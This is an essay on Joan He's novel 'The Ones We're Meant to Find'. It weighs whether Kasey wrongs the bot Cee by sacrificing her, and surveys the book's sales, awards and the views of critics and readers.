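Kasey defends her plan to put humanity in stasis by arguing that life is a right, and in a passage jessicaludden quotes, she adds, "Together we pay this price." In *Poignant & heartbreakingly beautiful*, kalventure quotes a related argument from a proof copy, that nobody lives without consequences and one person's needs will deny another's. The sleepers do share the sacrifice, since each gives up a thousand years of freedom and expects to get it back. Cee, however, gives up her life, and nobody asked her before assigning her the job.

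Kasey could answer that a bot has no right to life, but that is hard to reconcile with her belief that minds are what matter. She could instead say that one life is a small sacrifice to save humanity. Many people would agree, but this reasoning treats life as a quantity to maximise, and rights are supposed to protect people from being weighed that way. Cee may be generous enough to accept the sacrifice, but that doesn't entitle Kasey to have made the decision for her.

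Kasey should have known from her own grief not to arrange to live again at Cee's expense. She blamed Celia's death on strangers who had lived as they liked and left poison in the water that others swam in. The parallel is probably deliberate, since Joan He told Grid that the twist and the sisters' relationship both mirror one character's idea that everyone lives at the expense of someone else.

### The confrontation that never comes

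mgdoherty accepts that Cee goes willingly and for moving reasons, and still thinks the ending fails her. Her death will be Kasey's fault, and she never gets to say so. mgdoherty even drafts the missing speech, in which Cee tells her creator that she has a right to exist and shouldn't have to die for someone else's principles. The reasons for her death are also vague. They seem to involve the "Ester laws" about bots, which mgdoherty says the novel never explains. Other readers minded the silence too. outsidestar disliked not seeing the real ending, and kalventure felt that the book was missing one altogether.

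catecrabb, who gave the book five stars, doesn't complain about the gap. The ending leaves a hole, in this reader's view, that only the reader's own answer to the choice between love and logic could fill. Joan He would probably be pleased with that. She told Grid that she would be happy if people finished the book with more questions than answers, and that supplying many answers to problems nobody has solved would be disingenuous. There is a practical obstacle as well, because Kasey can't hear a word until Cee has woken her, and waking her is what kills Cee.

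This explains why Cee can't argue with Kasey, but mgdoherty would have accepted a final word from Cee. She could have said it to a closed pod, since she narrates her own chapters and talks to a boat. Joan He could also have shown Kasey opening her eyes and still left readers to argue about whether Cee should have woken her.

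## How critics and readers received the novel

Professional reviewers mostly admired the novel, while readers have been more divided. In their posts, readers argued over whether Cee had to die and whose fault it was. Professional reviewers did not discuss these questions because they avoided revealing what she is.

### Sales and honours

On Fierce Reads, its young adult site, Roaring Brook's owner Macmillan calls the book a *New York Times* bestseller and an "indie" bestseller, meaning one at independent bookshops. Charts from the American Booksellers Association, those shops' trade body, support the indie claim. The novel entered the young adult chart at number nine in its first week on sale, according to the association's *Trade Paperback Fiction* (2021), which covers every kind of book despite its title. It was at number eleven a week later, in *Indie Bestsellers* (2021). Publishers Weekly's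 *The On-Sale Calendar* gives a figure of 50,000 copies, presumably the announced first printing, compared with 150,000 for a picture book by the actor Channing Tatum out the same month.

BookPage gave the novel a starred review. According to TeachingBooks' *Book Awards & Distinctions*, a national association of librarians placed it in the top ten of its 2022 Best Fiction for Young Adults list. School Library Journal also named it one of the best books of 2021. Locus' *2021 Cybils Awards Finalists* (2022) lists it among six finalists for a young adult speculative fiction prize that book bloggers award, and Locus' *2021 Cybils Awards Winners* (2022) lists Margaret Rogerson's *Vespertine* as the winner.

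The novel was also nominated for the 2021 Goodreads Choice Award in young adult fantasy and science fiction, as the reader elle_mentbooks noted at the time. The nomination is weak evidence of critical acclaim, because Goodreads picks twenty books in each category from its own statistics and requires an average rating of at least 3.50, according to its *2021 Rules & Eligibility*. Goodreads announced Leigh Bardugo's *Rule of Wolves* as the winner.

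By early 2026, 11,448 people had rated the novel on Goodreads, giving it an average of 3.54 out of five stars. About 52% gave it four or five stars, and 16% gave it one or two, including 3% who gave it one. Nearly two thirds of the ratings are threes and fours, although Goodreads reviewers often write as if readers could only love or hate the book.

### Does the second half make up for the first?

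Reviewers disagreed mostly about the first half. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine, found the pacing "maddeningly slow at first", though the action speeds up midway and stays fast to the end, and thought the setting often wasn't solid enough to anchor readers. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book "well-paced". Kirsten Kowalewski of the horror site Monster Librarian complained of a very slow start but thought both worlds came to life. In her Stanford Daily article *‘The Ones We’re Meant to Find’ poses critical questions on climate accountability* (2021), Melissa Tariq Rodriguez, a high-school student, also thought parts of the first half dragged and found Kasey's chapters more long-winded than Cee's.

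Maya Gittelman, writing for Reactor, concedes that the world-building is sometimes opaque early on, but argues that many of the genre's classics are no clearer and that the second half "thoroughly pays off". Gittelman ranks the novel among the strongest science fiction they have ever read. Michael Berry of Common Sense Media thinks that too many puzzles can make a book confusing, but that this one keeps readers engaged while they are off balance. Berry calls Joan He's world-building skills "formidable", nearly the opposite of the Kirkus verdict.

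Other reviewers treated the uncertainty as part of the design. The School Library Journal reviewer thought the unreliable narrators set up a tense plot, and recommended the book as a "first purchase" for libraries and a good choice for book clubs. The BookPage reviewer thought the twists served the characters rather than just satisfying a formula. The reviewer for The Bulletin of the Center for Children's Books, in an extract that BookBrowse reprints, even saw merit in the slow pace because it gives Cee's suffering "the space it deserves".

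Reviewers who admired the novel also got confused. Berry calls Kay the older sister, and Gittelman at one point swaps the sisters' names. Careless reading therefore can't explain the complaint from the reviewer at Books, Bones & Buffy. She loved the prose, enjoyed the romance, preferred Cee's chapters to Kasey's and found the reveal "pretty mind blowing". But once it emerged that the two stories weren't simultaneous, the frequent shifts between them left her struggling to pick the book up, and she concluded that Joan He's secrecy had "backfired" for her.

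Goodreads reviewers mostly agree that the book improves after the reveal, but not about whether it improves enough. CW, who blogs at The Quiet Pond, calls everything after the reveal amazing but still thinks the good half doesn't justify the slow one. Chelsea Humphrey thinks it does, and read the last 40% in one sitting. hillary gave the book four and a half stars, taking off half a star because things stayed confusing "for a little too long". Hailey gave up at 68%, well past the reveal.

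### How much confusion did the twist need?

Some of the confusion was unavoidable. To make readers take Cee for Celia, Joan He had to hide that a bot could pass for human, even to itself, and that a thousand years separate the two stories. So she couldn't explain early on what bots in this world can do, or give dates for Cee's chapters. The complaint about timelines at Books, Bones & Buffy is in effect a complaint about the twist, because clear dates would have given it away.

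The same reviewer's complaint about ranks is different, because nothing about Cee depends on whether Kasey's rank of 2 is high or low. The novel could have explained this in one sentence. Kasey's ban from science is harder to judge. If her crime involved bots, an early explanation might have helped readers guess the truth about Cee. That would justify delaying the explanation, but not skimping on it.

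emily_journals, a reader on The StoryGraph, takes the argument further. In this reader's view, Joan He left much of the world for readers to fill in because of how she wanted to present the twist, and this held back the themes and characters as well. That seems right about bots in particular. A novel that conceals what bots can be for more than half its length has only the remainder in which to explore how people treat them, and it still has to explain the plot. mgdoherty's complaint that nobody ever explains the laws on bots is about those later chapters, where there was nothing left to protect.

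Delaying the reveal also left a lot of history to explain near the end. Andrae, who gave the book one and a half stars on Goodreads, describes a six-year jump followed by a twelve-page history of everything that happened between Kasey's time and Cee's. Andrae calls it an info dump and wanted those events in the story itself. Joan He couldn't have told this history before the reveal, but she could perhaps have spread more of it over the chapters that follow.

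Confusion probably doesn't help a twist either. A reader who is confidently wrong is easier to surprise than one who is lost, and the premise misleads readers well enough without confusing them. Both garik16 and the reader at Books, Bones & Buffy noticed the mismatch in the timelines, but garik16 still gave the book nine out of ten, while the other felt "lost at sea". Their reactions may have differed because of how much else each was trying to work out at the time.

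Joan He seems to have known that readers were struggling with the novel. Three days after publication, she posted a round-up of frequently asked questions on Goodreads. It included a section on the timeline, marked with a spoiler warning, and another on the open ending, which she defended by saying that she prefers less to more.

### What the reviewers left out

None of these reviewers reveals that Cee is a bot. They differ in how far they touch on bots or personhood at all.

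| Reviewer | Mention of bots | What the reviewer treats as the book's main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Cee's "rudimentary" companion | Personhood, memory and self-determination, with climate, class and sisterhood |
| BookPage | "An old robot" | Whether the people who caused the damage can repair it |
| Publishers Weekly | Cee's companion | Asian sisterhood, human nature, choice and consequence |
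| School Library Journal | None | The sisters' bond and the climate disaster |
| Kirkus Reviews | None | The sisters' bond and human selfishness |
| Common Sense Media | A topic label, "Robots" | Sisterhood, with family questions on climate, memory and government secrecy |
| Monster Librarian | None | Survival at the price of freedom |
| The Stanford Daily | "Artificial intelligence", as a theme | Climate, identity and free will |

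The reviewers were probably avoiding spoilers. The reviewer at Books, Bones & Buffy declines to discuss specifics for that reason. garik16 writes at length about how "the reveal" tests Cee's love for others against her love for herself, but never says what she learns. The BookPage reviewer ends by hinting that both sisters are more than they seem. Some summaries go further and repeat the book's deception as fact. The Kirkus Reviews critic calls the missing sister "Cee" and describes her surviving on the island while Kasey investigates.

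Reviewers found it hard to keep Cee's nature secret. The Books, Bones & Buffy reviewer describes Operation Reset, including the bot that is to wake Kasey, and mentions Cee's inexplicable urge to find her sister. She adds that the two stories are set far apart in time. Anyone who put those facts together could work out what Cee is. On The StoryGraph, librarianlex compares the book to *Westworld*, which is also a hint. A library catalogue files the novel under "Robots", but that gives little away because the robot U-me appears in the first chapter.

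But avoiding spoilers explains only the reviewers' silence about Cee. Kasey doubts her own humanity in the second chapter, and U-me defines "heartless" in the first, so reviewers could have discussed both without giving anything away. The Kirkus critic notes that Kasey moves among people "like an alien or ghost", and Rodriguez calls her thinking "almost robotic" and finds that Cee seems surer of who she is. Neither asks what makes someone human. Gittelman does, wondering what people are "if not our choices, or our memories", and Berry comes close with a question for families about losing their memories, and neither of them reveals the secret. Reviews in the trade magazines run to only a paragraph or so, which left critics little room for philosophy once they had described two settings and two sisters.

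The SF Encyclopedia entry is even shorter, but it mentions the problem of defining a human being "in the new era". The phrase suits the story, in which the old definition is a thousand years out of date. However, the entry describes Cee only as one of two sisters searching for each other.

Not all the readers who gave away the plot discussed Cee. Andrae, for example, reveals the thousand-year gap to complain about the structure. Most of the detailed argument about what Kasey owed Cee comes from a few readers, such as annavdn, jessicaludden and mgdoherty, and from cannibalgender's objection to the treatment of autism.

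Joan He had hoped that climate change wouldn't take over the story, but for emma, a popular Goodreads reviewer, it did. emma read the book in 100-degree heat with wildfire smoke in the air, and reviewed it days after floods had shut down her city. She argued that Philip K. Dick could make robots fun because his readers didn't have listening devices in their homes. She thought the novel was well done but hated every second of it, and gave it three stars.

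In *Empathy as an Answer to Challenges of the Anthropocene*, Cicholewski (2023) mentions the novel's "post-apocalyptic setting" in a single sentence about Asian American young adult fiction on environmental problems, then turns to novels by Malinda Lo and Cindy Pon because they connect social and environmental issues so explicitly. Cicholewski notes that research on Asian American young adult literature is scarce and mostly about realist fiction.

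The article's argument is worth testing on Joan He's novel. In Pon's *Want*, teenage activists resort to kidnapping and bombing, and Cicholewski argues that their empathy keeps them likeable and sets them apart from a villain who has none. Readers who identify with them are more likely to support their cause. Kasey would be a much harder case, since she feels little for most people and still sets out to save them.
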